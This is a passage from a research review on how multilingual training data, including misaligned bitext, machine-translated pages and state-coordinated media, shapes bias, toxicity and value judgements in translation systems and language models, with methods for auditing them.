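| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 3,029 | 70 | 47.4 | 47.0 |
| Basque | 1,167 | 1,373 | 129 | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| Western Persian | 700 | 844 | 80 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 1,171 | 247 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 1,483 | 360 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| All eight | 17,080 | 14,007 | 1,853 | – | – |

The strict filter cut toxicity by 89 percent with almost no loss of quality. This is good evidence that one-sided pairs teach systems to add insults, since the training data was the only planned difference between the systems. The mild filter cut toxicity by 18 percent, and the increases in Basque and Persian suggest that differences of that size may be due to chance. *Seamless* (2023), which describes a later Meta system for speech and text, reports using the mild setting.

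But the same word lists were used to choose which pairs to remove and to score the results, so insults missing from the lists don't count. In the NLLB project's own test on machine-translated comments, the lists caught 71 percent of the toxic comments in English but an average of 23 percent in the other languages. The definition also ignores toxicity that a translation removes, so a system could mistranslate every insult as something inoffensive and still get a perfect score.

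### Religious output from meaningless input

In 2018, users noticed that Google Translate could turn nonsense syllables and repeated words, entered as languages such as Somali or Māori, into English sentences in biblical style, some about the end times. The probable cause is that religious texts make up a large share of the bitext in small languages. Under the formula above, a model given a meaningless source has little to use besides the words it has already written, so it should produce the kind of sentence it has most often seen paired with that language.

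The best support for this explanation comes from the Bible-trained systems for Brazilian Indigenous languages described earlier. Changing the English side of their training data seemed to stop the stray scripture, as expected if the explanation is right. It remains unproven for Google Translate, whose training data isn't public.

Added toxicity shows a similar pattern. Costa-jussà and colleagues included invented words such as "blicket" and "coodle" in their templates, and 3.0 percent of the translations of sentences with these words contained a toxic word, the highest rate of any category. However, some of the invented words resemble real slang, such as "doff", which is close to a South African word for "stupid".

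Slang, new words and rare names may be nearly as uninformative to a translation system as nonsense. An auditor can enter a few hundred nonsense strings in each of several languages and sort the output by subject. If religious output is more common in languages whose bitext contains a larger share of religious text, this supports the view that the output comes from the training data.

### Gender

Researchers have looked for gender skew in both training text and output. In *The Gender-GAP Pipeline*, Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023) counted words such as "mother", "father" and "man" in 55 languages. In Common Crawl, masculine words averaged 0.260 percent of the text and feminine words 0.212 percent, or about 123 masculine words for every 100 feminine ones. English was nearly balanced, at 0.115 percent masculine and 0.120 percent feminine. For bitext, *SeamlessM4T* (2023) reports that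 masculine words predominate in most of the English datasets its developers checked, which included mined training data.

Such counts can mislead, partly because of grammar. In the English sentences in FLORES, 0.065 percent of words are masculine and 0.121 percent are feminine. In human translations of the same sentences, the averages across languages are 0.144 and 0.128 percent. Part of the masculine increase probably comes from words like Spanish "abuelos", which can mean either "grandfathers" or "grandparents" and which the method counts as both masculine and unspecified. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (2024) uses a language model instead of a word list to analyze the Spanish side of corpora such as CCAligned.

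How a corpus describes women matters as well as how often it mentions them. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) describes a United Nations corpus that looked fairly gender-balanced largely because of phrases like "violence against women". A system trained on it could encounter many mentions of women but none that describe a woman as an engineer.

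Translating from a language without gendered pronouns gives a more direct test, because the system usually has to choose a gender. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested translation into English from Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. Every system favored masculine pronouns where stereotypes could influence the choice. In sentences about leadership and professional success, Google Translate and a 2023 version of GPT-4 used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones.

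The same study shows that a few thousand consistent pairs can teach a model a rule. The researchers further trained mBART-50, an older translation model, on 5,430 examples in which "one" stood for a person of unknown gender. Its accuracy on the benchmark rose from about 16 to 88 percent, and the rule carried over to Estonian and Azerbaijani, which weren't in the examples. A harmful rule might spread between languages in the same way, although examples used in final training probably have more influence than the same number scattered through a web crawl.

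In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) found that more recent models still systematically favor masculine forms. They had dedicated translation systems and general language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, translate 1,827 Basque sentences about people in various occupations into Spanish and French. General language models learn mostly from ordinary text, so bad pairs can't be the only cause.

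Murillo and colleagues also compared the output with employment figures for the Basque Country, using a score that amounts to

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{share of feminine forms in the output}}{\text{share of women in the occupation}}-1$$

If women held 80 percent of the jobs in an occupation and the system used the feminine form 40 percent of the time, the score would be −0.5. The choice of reference also matters here, because a system that matched the employment figures exactly would score 0 and still use "he" for nearly every member of a male-dominated trade.

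### A test for errors that lean

An auditor can test any translation system, including a language model used as a translator, in five steps:

1. Write several hundred source sentences that are neutral in sentiment, gender and politeness, in sets that differ only in the person described. "The widow next door bought a radio" could become "The student next door bought a radio". Add a few insults and compliments to see whether the system softens them.
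2. Translate them with the system, and have professional translators do a sample. The human versions show which choices the language forces on everyone, such as a formal or informal "you".
3. Mix the two kinds of translation and give them, unlabelled, to at least two native speakers. Each rater separately marks whether a translation is harsher, warmer, more polite or less polite than the source, and whether it adds a gender.
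4. Where the source leaves gender or politeness open, accept every option as correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) applies this rule to gender. No single translation is then an error, and only the overall shares can show a lean.
5. Count the errors in each direction, separately for each group of people.

The last step matters most. Suppose that two systems each translate 500 sentences about women and the same 500 about men, and that each gets the tone wrong 60 times:

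| System | Women: too harsh | Women: too warm | Men: too harsh | Men: too warm | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 60 |
| B | 26 | 4 | 5 | 25 | 60 |

Both systems have an error rate of 6 percent, and their totals in each direction are similar. A makes 29 harsh and 31 warm errors, and B makes 31 harsh and 29 warm ones. But 26 of B's 30 errors about women are too harsh. If errors in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 6 times in 100,000. On balance, B makes 4.4 percent of the sentences about women harsher and 4.0 percent of those about men warmer. This creates a gap of 8.4 percentage points between sentences that were identical in the source, while A's errors create no gap.

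This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which can be badly wrong when sentences are built from templates. In the NLLB test, each description appeared in about 780 sentences, so one mistranslated word could produce hundreds of errors. The auditor should therefore count each mistranslated word once or use a different sentence for every item. Detecting a weaker lean requires a larger test. A 60–40 split takes about 194 errors to detect, as in the corpus audit, or about 3,200 sentences for each group at an error rate of 6 percent.

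## Comparing a model's answers across languages and tracing the cause

Unlike a translation, a language model's opinion has no source sentence to check it against. The usual test is to ask a model the same value-laden questions in two or more languages and compare its answers with each other and with a reference, such as a survey of the language's speakers. Differences are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that scraped text caused them, because several other things can also make a model answer differently in Hindi than in English.

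### Asking the same question in two languages

Most researchers use questions that people have already answered in surveys. The World Values Survey is a common choice because its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Another common choice is the Values Survey Module, a set of 24 questions used to score cultures on dimensions such as long-term orientation.

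Models generate text partly at random, so one answer per question isn't enough. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with European survey respondents, collected 20 answers to each question from each model. Even 20 answers give only a rough estimate for a single question. If 10 of them are "yes", the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's true share of "yes" answers runs from about 28 to 72 percent. Averaging over many questions narrows the interval.

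Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't show whether its answer depends on the wording. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) collected 288,000 answers from JEV, a model that gives a probability for every answer option instead of writing text. Its answers had a repeatability of 0.997, where 1 is perfect, but a model that consistent can still answer differently when the question is rephrased. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites earlier work in which rephrasing questions and answer options significantly changed models' responses. An auditor should therefore write several versions of each question and count the versions, rather than the repeats, as separate evidence.

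### What else can produce a gap

A model's answers may differ between languages because the question changed in translation. If a question about obeying parents is translated with a verb closer to "respect", more agreement in that language isn't evidence about the model's values. The best remedy is to give the model a questionnaire in the same wording that people have answered. The World Values Survey translates its questions into every language that at least 15 percent of a participating country's population speaks as a first language, and its latest wave had more than 50 translations. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses these official translations to prompt models.

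Many under-resourced languages have no official version. For these, two translators should work separately, and a third speaker should compare their translations. Translating the question back into English isn't a sufficient check, because the return translation can undo a consistent error, as in the round-trip training described earlier.

Weak command of a language can look like moderate opinion. Suppose that a model would answer 2 on a scale from 1 to 10 whenever it understood a question, but that in some language it understands only 60 percent of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Guesses average 5.5, so the model's average becomes

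$$0.6\times 2+0.4\times 5.5=3.4$$

If the language's speakers average 4.5, the model now appears much closer to their average than it did in English, although it has learned nothing about their views.

To correct for this, the auditor can add control questions in the same format with answers that nobody disputes. For example, the model should rate the wrongness of poisoning a well as 10 out of 10. If it averages 8.2 on such questions, the same formula gives an understanding rate of 60 percent, and the auditor can work back from 3.4 to 2. This correction is rough because real models seldom guess evenly, and some prefer the first or middle option. Agreement with both a statement and its opposite is still a good warning sign.

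This confound is probably large in small languages. In *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), five models scored between 86 and 96 percent in English on one version of a standard moral test, and between 54 and 87 percent in Vietnamese. The earlier *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) found a related pattern between models, where differences in the values they expressed went along with differences in how well they generated text.

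Refusals can also create a gap, or hide one. Models tend to follow their developers' safety rules less reliably in small languages, so a model may decline a question in English and answer it in Khmer. Suppose that a model declines a share *r* of the questions and gives a particular answer to a share *s* of the rest. If it had answered everything, the share giving that answer would lie between

$$(1-r)s \quad\text{and}\quad (1-r)s+r$$

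With *s* at 70 percent and a refusal rate of 2.5 percent, the range is 68 to 71 percent. With a refusal rate of 33.6 percent, it is 46 to 80 percent, which is too wide to support most conclusions. Both refusal rates come from a political audit discussed below. Auditors should report the refusal rate for each language and calculate the result with and without the refused questions.

Finally, speakers of a language disagree with one another. If half of them answer 1 and half answer 10, their average is 5.5, and a model that always picks 5 or 6 matches that average even though no speaker gave either answer. Comparing whole distributions of answers exposes this mismatch. Comparing the model with separate groups of speakers, such as the young and the old or the residents of different countries, also helps. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for instance, compares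 models separately with Arabic-speaking respondents in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* cites a warning that the World Values Survey's value scales don't measure quite the same thing in every country, except among advanced post-industrial democracies. A model whose answers differ slightly from a country's survey score may therefore not be wrong about the country.

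### Subtracting the general effect of a language

Some of these problems affect every question in a language about equally. For example, a model might agree more often in one language whatever the subject. A difference-in-differences calculation removes such effects by subtracting the gap between languages on control questions from the gap on the questions of interest.

In the marriage example, which uses invented numbers, the model sided with the parents 40 times out of 100 in the under-resourced language and 20 times out of 100 in English. The auditor adds questions of similar form and difficulty on a subject the suspected text doesn't cover, such as whether a tenant should let the landlord choose the color of the walls.

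| Share of answers that defer to the other person | Under-resourced language | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents choosing a spouse | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Landlord choosing a wall color | 42% | 30% | 12 points |

The difference between the two gaps is

$$(40-20)-(42-30)=8$$

so 12 of the 20 points probably reflect a general tendency to defer in this language, and only 8 are specific to marriage. If each percentage comes from 400 independent answers, the 95 percent interval for the 8 points runs from about −1 to 17, and the auditor can't rule out that there is no specific effect. With 2,000 answers each, it runs from about 4 to 12.

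The calculation assumes that the language would otherwise affect both sets of questions equally. That assumption fails if, for instance, the model knows the word for "landlord" but not the one for "suitor". The result also doesn't measure how the scraped text changed the model. In the original example, the scraped translations lowered support for the parents by 15 points, but support was still 20 points above the English level, so someone who compared only the two languages might conclude that the text had raised it.

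### Value surveys in several languages

The clearest result among the larger recent studies is that a question's language affects a model's answers less than one might expect. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked ten models 63 survey questions in 11 languages for *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025). The language affected the answers, but all the models, regardless of origin, gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. Telling a model to answer from a country's perspective brought it closer to that country's respondents than asking in the country's language did. Doing both worked no better than stating the perspective in English.

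So a model may have learned what people in a country think without using that knowledge when a prompt is merely written in their language. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin et al., 2025) similarly reports that models often defaulted to English-centered answers in other languages, but gave noticeably more local ones once the prompt supplied the cultural context.

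*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People within each country varied widely in the responses they preferred, but the models' responses mostly expressed secular values and an emphasis on self-expression in every language. The exception was Hindi, in which some models switched to more traditional, security-minded responses. This may be because Hindi web text is more traditional, but weaker command of Hindi or different post-training could also have contributed.

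Better language skills don't reliably bring a model closer to a country's values. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared the distribution of models' answers with survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. In Portuguese, the match clearly improved with model ability, but the pattern was inconsistent in the other languages. If weak language skills were the only obstacle, one would expect the match to improve more consistently.

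Asseri and Asseri separated the language of the question from the identity the model was asked to adopt. They gave JEV 12 Saudi personas and 12 matching American ones, in English and Arabic. The gap between the personas' answers was in the expected direction in both languages, but it covered 87 percent of the expected Saudi–American difference in English and only 62 percent in Arabic. When the researchers mixed the languages, the the size of the gap depended mainly on the language of the questions, not the language of the persona descriptions, so asking in Arabic made the simulated Saudis and Americans more alike. In both languages, JEV reversed the expected difference in long-term orientation.

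### Moral dilemmas

Unlike surveys of general opinions, moral dilemmas require a model to judge a particular case. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models on dilemmas from four collections in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The human judges were English speakers for two collections and Chinese for a third, and the researchers machine-translated these three into the other languages. For the fourth, UniMoral, people had judged dilemmas separately in each of the six languages.

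One would expect models to do best in the language of the people who made the judgements. On the Chinese collection, however, they scored highest in Russian, with English slightly ahead of Chinese. On UniMoral, with each language scored against its own speakers, the F1 scores were:

| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

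Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation errors nor the origin of the judgements can fully explain the English advantage. The UniMoral scores support this, but they also depend on how much the annotators agreed. If the Hindi annotators disagreed more among themselves, the majority verdict would be harder to predict in Hindi, even for a model that understood the language perfectly.

The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. The researchers had another language model label the best-performing model's explanations. Reasoning from consequences was the most common type in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duty was more common. They also tested whether the moral values of the people who judged the UniMoral dilemmas predicted the models' choices. Concern about harm to others, which many psychologists consider close to universal, was not a significant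 predictor in any language. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the values tested was. A model can thus give a different verdict in Hindi without reflecting the values of Hindi speakers any better.

Farid and colleagues also searched the training data of one model, OLMo-2-32B, for phrases that appeared in its explanations. About 97 percent of the web documents that matched English explanations were in English, and 89 percent of those that matched Chinese explanations were in Chinese. These figures are weak evidence that the model draws on each language's own text, because the search matched exact sequences of words and could hardly have found an English source for an idea expressed in Chinese. Only about 3 percent of the words in the English explanations appeared in a matching passage, and the researchers caution that a match doesn't show that a document influenced the judgement.

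The language a model reasons in can affect its answers more than the language of the question. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the two separately, for example by presenting a dilemma in English and asking for reasoning in Chinese. Across 13 models, the reasoning language accounted for about twice as much of the variation in verdicts as the language of the dilemma. If an auditor lets a model choose its reasoning language, the model may reason in English before answering in Khmer, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that Khmer text had no effect.

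### From state media to a chatbot's answers

The most complete attempt to trace a gap to its cause is a study of state media by CSMaP, a New York University research center, and its partners. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and five colleagues published it in *Nature* in May 2026. In six parts, it follows Chinese state-coordinated text (news that the state scripted or selected) from training data to commercial models' answers.

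In Study 1, researchers searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, for five-word sequences shared with two sets of articles. One set was 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to government scripts, and the other was 198,872 articles from the app Xuexi Qiangguo. The match rate was 1.64 percent overall and close to that for documents about soccer or the weather, but it ranged from 3.3 to 24 percent among documents that named political leaders or institutions. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering by publishers' web addresses would have missed most of them. This descriptive study shows that the text is available to developers, but not that it changes a model.

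Study 2 found that commercial models have memorized phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media. Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and a similar number typical of other Chinese web text, then gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each phrase. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as the other phrases. Predictable wording doesn't explain this, since the state phrases had more possible endings. The result is good evidence that the models trained on such phrases, but it doesn't show that this affected their opinions.

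Study 3, the only experiment on training data, found that training on state-controlled news changes a model's answers. The researchers continued the pretraining of three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, one each on scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, and ordinary Chinese web pages. They gave every version the same English instruction training and asked it 144 political questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the answer of a version without the extra Chinese text.

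After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer in Chinese almost 80 percent of the time. All three sets made its answers more favorable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered in Chinese that China was not an autocracy, while the version trained on ordinary web pages answered that it was. The effect was weaker in English and spread most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. Answers about other countries changed much less.

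The experiment supports a causal claim about this model, but how far the result applies to commercial models is less certain. One of the paper's referees objected that propaganda is a small part of a varied mixture in real training, whereas this model was trained on almost nothing else at the end. The researchers replied that propaganda makes up a large share of the training text on sensitive subjects, as Study 1 shows, but agreed that the experiment can't reproduce commercial training. They also note that text used late in training probably has more influence than text used early.

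**Study 4: Questions asked in Chinese get more favorable answers.** The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated each pair of answers into one language so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each question was asked in. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for other questions. Subtracting the second figure from the first removes the general effect of asking in Chinese and leaves a difference of 22.5 points.

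When language models judged the answers to a larger set of questions, they rated the answers to questions asked in Chinese as more favorable to China in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Only the language of the question varied, so the study shows that language causes the gap, but it can't identify which part of the training is responsible.

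In Study 5, the researchers repeated the comparison with questions from real users. They used 822 prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again answered more favorably in Chinese. This is the same kind of evidence as in Study 4, but it comes from more realistic questions. Such questions are uncommon, though. The researchers' figures imply that about 1.7 percent of the Chinese-language conversations in the ChatGPT collection began with a prompt about Chinese politics.

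**The pattern extends to other countries in Study 6.** The last study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language, which makes it easier to link a language to one government. Four models answered about 134 political questions per country, once in English and once in the country's language. The less free a country's press was, according to Reporters Without Borders, the more the answers in its own language favored its government.

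This result is correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including wealth and the amount of text in their languages. The researchers therefore also asked the models about the United States and China in the same languages. The answers generally didn't follow the same pattern, which is evidence against a general tendency for models to be kinder in some languages. However, the models did favor China somewhat more in the languages of less free countries. The original result also held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, except for one model in the comparison with Chinese.

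The study includes Turkmen, Tajik, Nepali and Haitian Creole, so it covers under-resourced languages better than most. But the researchers excluded languages that GPT-4o handled unreliably. This keeps the model's poor command of a language from skewing the comparison, but it also removes the languages where scraped text is likely to be worst.

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers have since repeated several studies with newer ones. The companion page *Cross-National Audit* describes the new version of Study 6, which includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A panel of six models judged most of the newer models' answers. The researchers also dropped every question that a model refused in either language, which they hadn't done before. Refusal rates ranged from 2.5 percent for GPT-5.5 to 33.6 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so DeepSeek's result is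 much less reliable.

The researchers report a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers in the local language across the 37 countries and China. Every newer model still gave more favorable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed state-media phrases considerably more often than the older ones.

### Which explanation fits

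The researchers acknowledge that each study, taken alone, has other possible explanations, and argue that state influence on training data best explains all six together. For China, this is persuasive. It doesn't follow that text in the language explains every gap an auditor might find. The main rivals are transfer from English, thin data and post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to answer and what to refuse. Each predicts something different:

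| Explanation | Expected pattern | Observation that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the language | Answers lean as the text does, mainly on subjects it covers | The gap changes when researchers retrain the same model without that text |
| Transfer from English | Answers stay close to the English ones on most subjects | Answers in the language change when researchers alter only the English training text |
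| Post-training | The gap differs between developers who use similar web text | The gap is missing before post-training and appears after it |
| Thin data | Answers are inconsistent or near the middle of the scale | The model fails control questions, and the gap shrinks as its command of the language improves |

Transfer from English is easiest to see where the correct local answer is known. In a smaller study in the same paper, the CSMaP researchers asked three models at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses, using the main languages of 59 countries. The models gave the American age 65 to 78 percent of the time. Many countries follow the American schedule, but where the official age differed, the models still gave the American one 51 to 69 percent of the time. Among those countries, GPT-4o gave the correct local age an estimated 8 percent of the time when 60 percent of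 the language's speakers lived in the country, and 17 percent when 98 percent did. Local text seems to have some influence, but much less than American sources. The most likely distortion in a small language may therefore be an answer close to the English one, which comparing the two languages would not reveal.

A shortage of training data probably doesn't explain the Chinese results. Chinese text is plentiful, and the gap was larger in the more capable models. It was 88.2 percent for Claude Opus against 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet, and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o against 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5. If poor command of Chinese were the cause, the gap should have been smaller in the more capable models. A shortage of data remains a serious possibility for moral judgements in Hindi or Vietnamese, where accuracy is low.

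Post-training can change such answers. When the researchers repeated Study 3 with Chinese instead of English instruction training, the scripted news had a smaller effect. They also found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered 99 percent of their questions more favorably to China than GPT-4o did, although its developer's choice of pretraining data could also explain this. But a single company's decisions can't easily explain why the gap runs in the same direction in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

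Government censorship could also influence a model by removing criticism. The model might then answer favorably because its training data contains little criticism in that language, even if the data includes no scripted articles. Study 3 shows that adding state text is enough to shift a model's answers. To measure the effect of missing criticism, researchers would have to add independent Chinese-language reporting in the same way and see how much the answers shifted back.

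Nearly all of this evidence concerns large languages and text originally written in them. None of these studies isolated the effect of misaligned bitext or machine-translated pages, and the official Chinese articles are very unlike faulty translations. The effect of machine-translated pages would be especially hard to isolate, because pages translated from English and transfer from English would both make a model's answers more like its English ones.

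Subject matter could help to show whether the translated articles or transfer from English makes a model's answers resemble its English ones. The translated advice articles described earlier are about careers, happiness and boats, not bride price or funerals. If they are responsible, the answers should resemble the English ones more closely on careers than on funerals. Transfer from English gives less reason to expect this difference, though English text also says more about careers than about bride price. An auditor could allow for this by asking the same questions in a language of similar size whose web text contains few translated articles. If the difference between careers and funerals were just as large there, the articles would probably not be the cause.

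## Training on machine-translated text: what experiments show

Training experiments can separate causes that a comparison of finished models can't, because the researchers choose the text each model learns from. Several teams have trained one model on machine-translated text and another on native text in the same language. The experiments below measured reading, reasoning, grammar and, in one case, the recognition of toxic language. None tested the models with questions about values, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

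### The case for translated text

Most of these researchers wanted to show that translated text is useful, and their argument is good. A small language will probably never have as much native web text as English, and much of what it has is poor. Translating the best English pages gives a model far more text, on more subjects, than the language's speakers are ever likely to publish.

In *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. The resulting corpus has 182 times as many Maltese tokens and 153 times as many Irish tokens as HPLT 3.0. They then trained models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each of either the translations or native web text from HPLT 2.0. Averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations matched the final score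 of those trained on native text after only 28 billion tokens, and scored about 15 percent higher after 100 billion.

Idahl and colleagues point out that the whole gain from training on translations might come from better source text, since they compared the best-rated English pages with ordinary web pages. Many standard multilingual tests are also translations from English. On tests written in Norwegian, however, models trained on native text did better throughout training at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster. On Norwegian adaptations of two English tests, the models trained on translations eventually scored higher.

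A test translated from English shares assumptions with training text translated from English, so a model that has absorbed those assumptions may score higher. The tests that provide the strongest evidence for using translated text could therefore fail to detect a shift toward the views of English speakers, or even give higher scores to models that have shifted.

### From Hindi to Swahili

*Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data* (Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2024) reports one of the first careful comparisons between models trained on Hindi or Gujarati web pages and models trained on English pages translated into those languages. The models had 28 or 85 million parameters, which was very small even in 2024. The researchers also tried removing translations to which a small model trained on native text assigned low probability.

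On a set of language-understanding tests, the larger Hindi model scored 77.6 when trained on native text, 74.3 when trained on unfiltered translations and 76.6 when trained on filtered ones. Training the filtered-translation model further on native text, equal to 10 percent of the original tokens, raised its score to 77.5. The largest gap between native text and unfiltered translations was 8 points, on a test of judging whether Hindi movie reviews were favorable, which depends on understanding praise and criticism. Filtering and the extra native text closed most of that gap too.

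Additional native text did less to restore grammar. When Doshi and colleagues translated Hindi pages into English and trained a model on the result, it scored 34.0 on a test of judging whether English sentences are acceptable, compared with 40.3 for a model trained on native English. Adding native text raised the score only to 35.8. English translated from Gujarati produced much weaker models than English translated from Hindi, possibly because the translations were worse.

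Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, applied the idea on a much larger scale. They used an NLLB model to translate English educational pages into nine languages, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 1.5 trillion tokens of the originals and translations. On reasoning and understanding tests, the model averaged 44.4 percent in Swahili and 38.7 percent in Welsh, compared with 40.2 and 32.3 percent for Gemma, a Google model twice its size.

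The model did no better than guessing on a test that Indonesian speakers had written about everyday life in their own culture. Each question offers two possible causes or effects, and the model chose correctly 48.8 percent of the time. After training on another 90 billion tokens, about half of them general web text in the ten languages, its score rose to 57.6 percent. Its French grammar and vocabulary score rose from 65.1 to 74.8, while its Swahili average stayed at 44.4.

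These gains probably come mostly from the general web text, though Wang and colleagues didn't train another copy on 90 billion more tokens of translations alone to check. The web text came from crawls such as mC4, so some of it was presumably machine-translated too. Nearly every "native" corpus in these experiments has this problem, which could make the measured differences between native and translated text too small.

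### Indonesian and Tamil in detail

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, came closest to testing local norms. They trained GPT-2 models, an older OpenAI design, in Indonesian and Tamil, with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters. For each language and size, they trained one model only on native text (4.3 billion tokens in Indonesian, 5.0 billion in Tamil) and another only on English web pages, books and encyclopedia articles translated by a small open system (2.9 billion tokens in Indonesian, 4.8 billion in Tamil). They then continued pretraining the translated-text models on native text, using 1 billion tokens in Indonesian and 2.5 billion in Tamil.

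They also had a language model simplify the English before translation, expecting simpler sentences to be easier to translate. Models trained on the simplified translations predicted native text less well, probably because simplification had removed some of the variety in words and sentence structure.

Larger models trained on translations predicted native text better than smaller ones, which suggests that they weren't just memorizing the quirks of translation. After additional training on native text, they also beat models trained only on the same amount of native text. In Tamil, they even beat models trained on twice as much native text. This is surprising because the translation system's Tamil score was very poor, at 4.6 BLEU.

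Finally, the researchers trained every model on labelled examples of particular tasks. Because such examples are scarce in both languages, they machine-translated English ones for training but used native test sets. The models had to judge whether a text is positive or negative (sentiment) and whether one sentence follows from another (inference). The figures are balanced accuracy, averaged over three rounds of task training. "No pretraining" refers to a model that learned only from the task examples.

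| Test | Parameters | No pretraining | Native text | Translated text | Translated, then native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian sentiment | 124M | 56.1 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 |
| Indonesian sentiment | 774M | 56.0 | 63.7 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Indonesian inference | 124M | 43.0 | 53.7 | 56.9 | 57.4 |
| Indonesian inference | 774M | 37.1 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| Tamil sentiment | 124M | 75.3 | 87.1 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
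| Tamil sentiment | 774M | 75.8 | 86.2 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| Tamil inference | 124M | 38.3 | 42.8 | 42.3 | 43.5 |
| Tamil inference | 774M | 40.0 | 43.4 | 43.6 | 45.6 |
| Indonesian toxicity | 124M | 41.3 | 52.6 | 42.5 | 47.6 |
| Indonesian toxicity | 774M | 41.0 | 54.7 | 45.2 | 48.3 |

On sentiment and inference tasks, models pretrained on translated text came close to those pretrained on native text or beat them, and adding native text usually helped a little more. Translated text helped much less with toxicity detection. At 124 million parameters, pretraining on native text raised the score by 11.3 points over no pretraining, while pretraining on translations raised it by 1.2. At 774 million, the gains were 13.7 and 4.2 points. Adding a billion tokens of native text increased the larger translation-trained model's gain from 4.2 to 7.3 points, a little over half the gain from native pretraining.

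### What the toxicity gap proves

The gap is too large to be explained by chance variation in the task training. It was about 9 or 10 points at every model size, while the standard deviation of scores across the three rounds was at most 2. But the researchers pretrained each model only once and tested toxicity in only one of the two languages.

A toxicity test measures whether a model can sort texts into categories such as hateful, rude and harmless. The score is a proxy for knowledge of local norms rather than a measure of the model's values. A model can classify every text correctly and still produce text that endorses the insults. A model that fails to recognize new Jakarta slang might still answer questions about marriage or religion as most Indonesians would.

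However, a model can apply a value badly because it lacks this knowledge. If a forum in Indonesia used one of these models as a moderator, the model's errors would affect which comments stayed up. Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether the models' errors were systematic, for example whether the translated-text models mostly flagged harmless posts or made more mistakes about some groups than others.

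The two corpora differed in content as well as in the origin of their sentences. Half of the English source text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value, which presumably contain few insults. A model trained only on textbooks by Indonesian authors might do just as badly on toxicity. The native corpus was also larger, but the models trained on translated text did better on inference, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain the toxicity result.

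All the models learned the difference between rude and hateful from the same translated English examples, so the native-text models were taught no more than the others about where Indonesians draw that line. The gap more likely arose because the native-text models had seen more Indonesian insults during pretraining and could connect the translated examples to the words people really use, which would make it mainly a difference in vocabulary.

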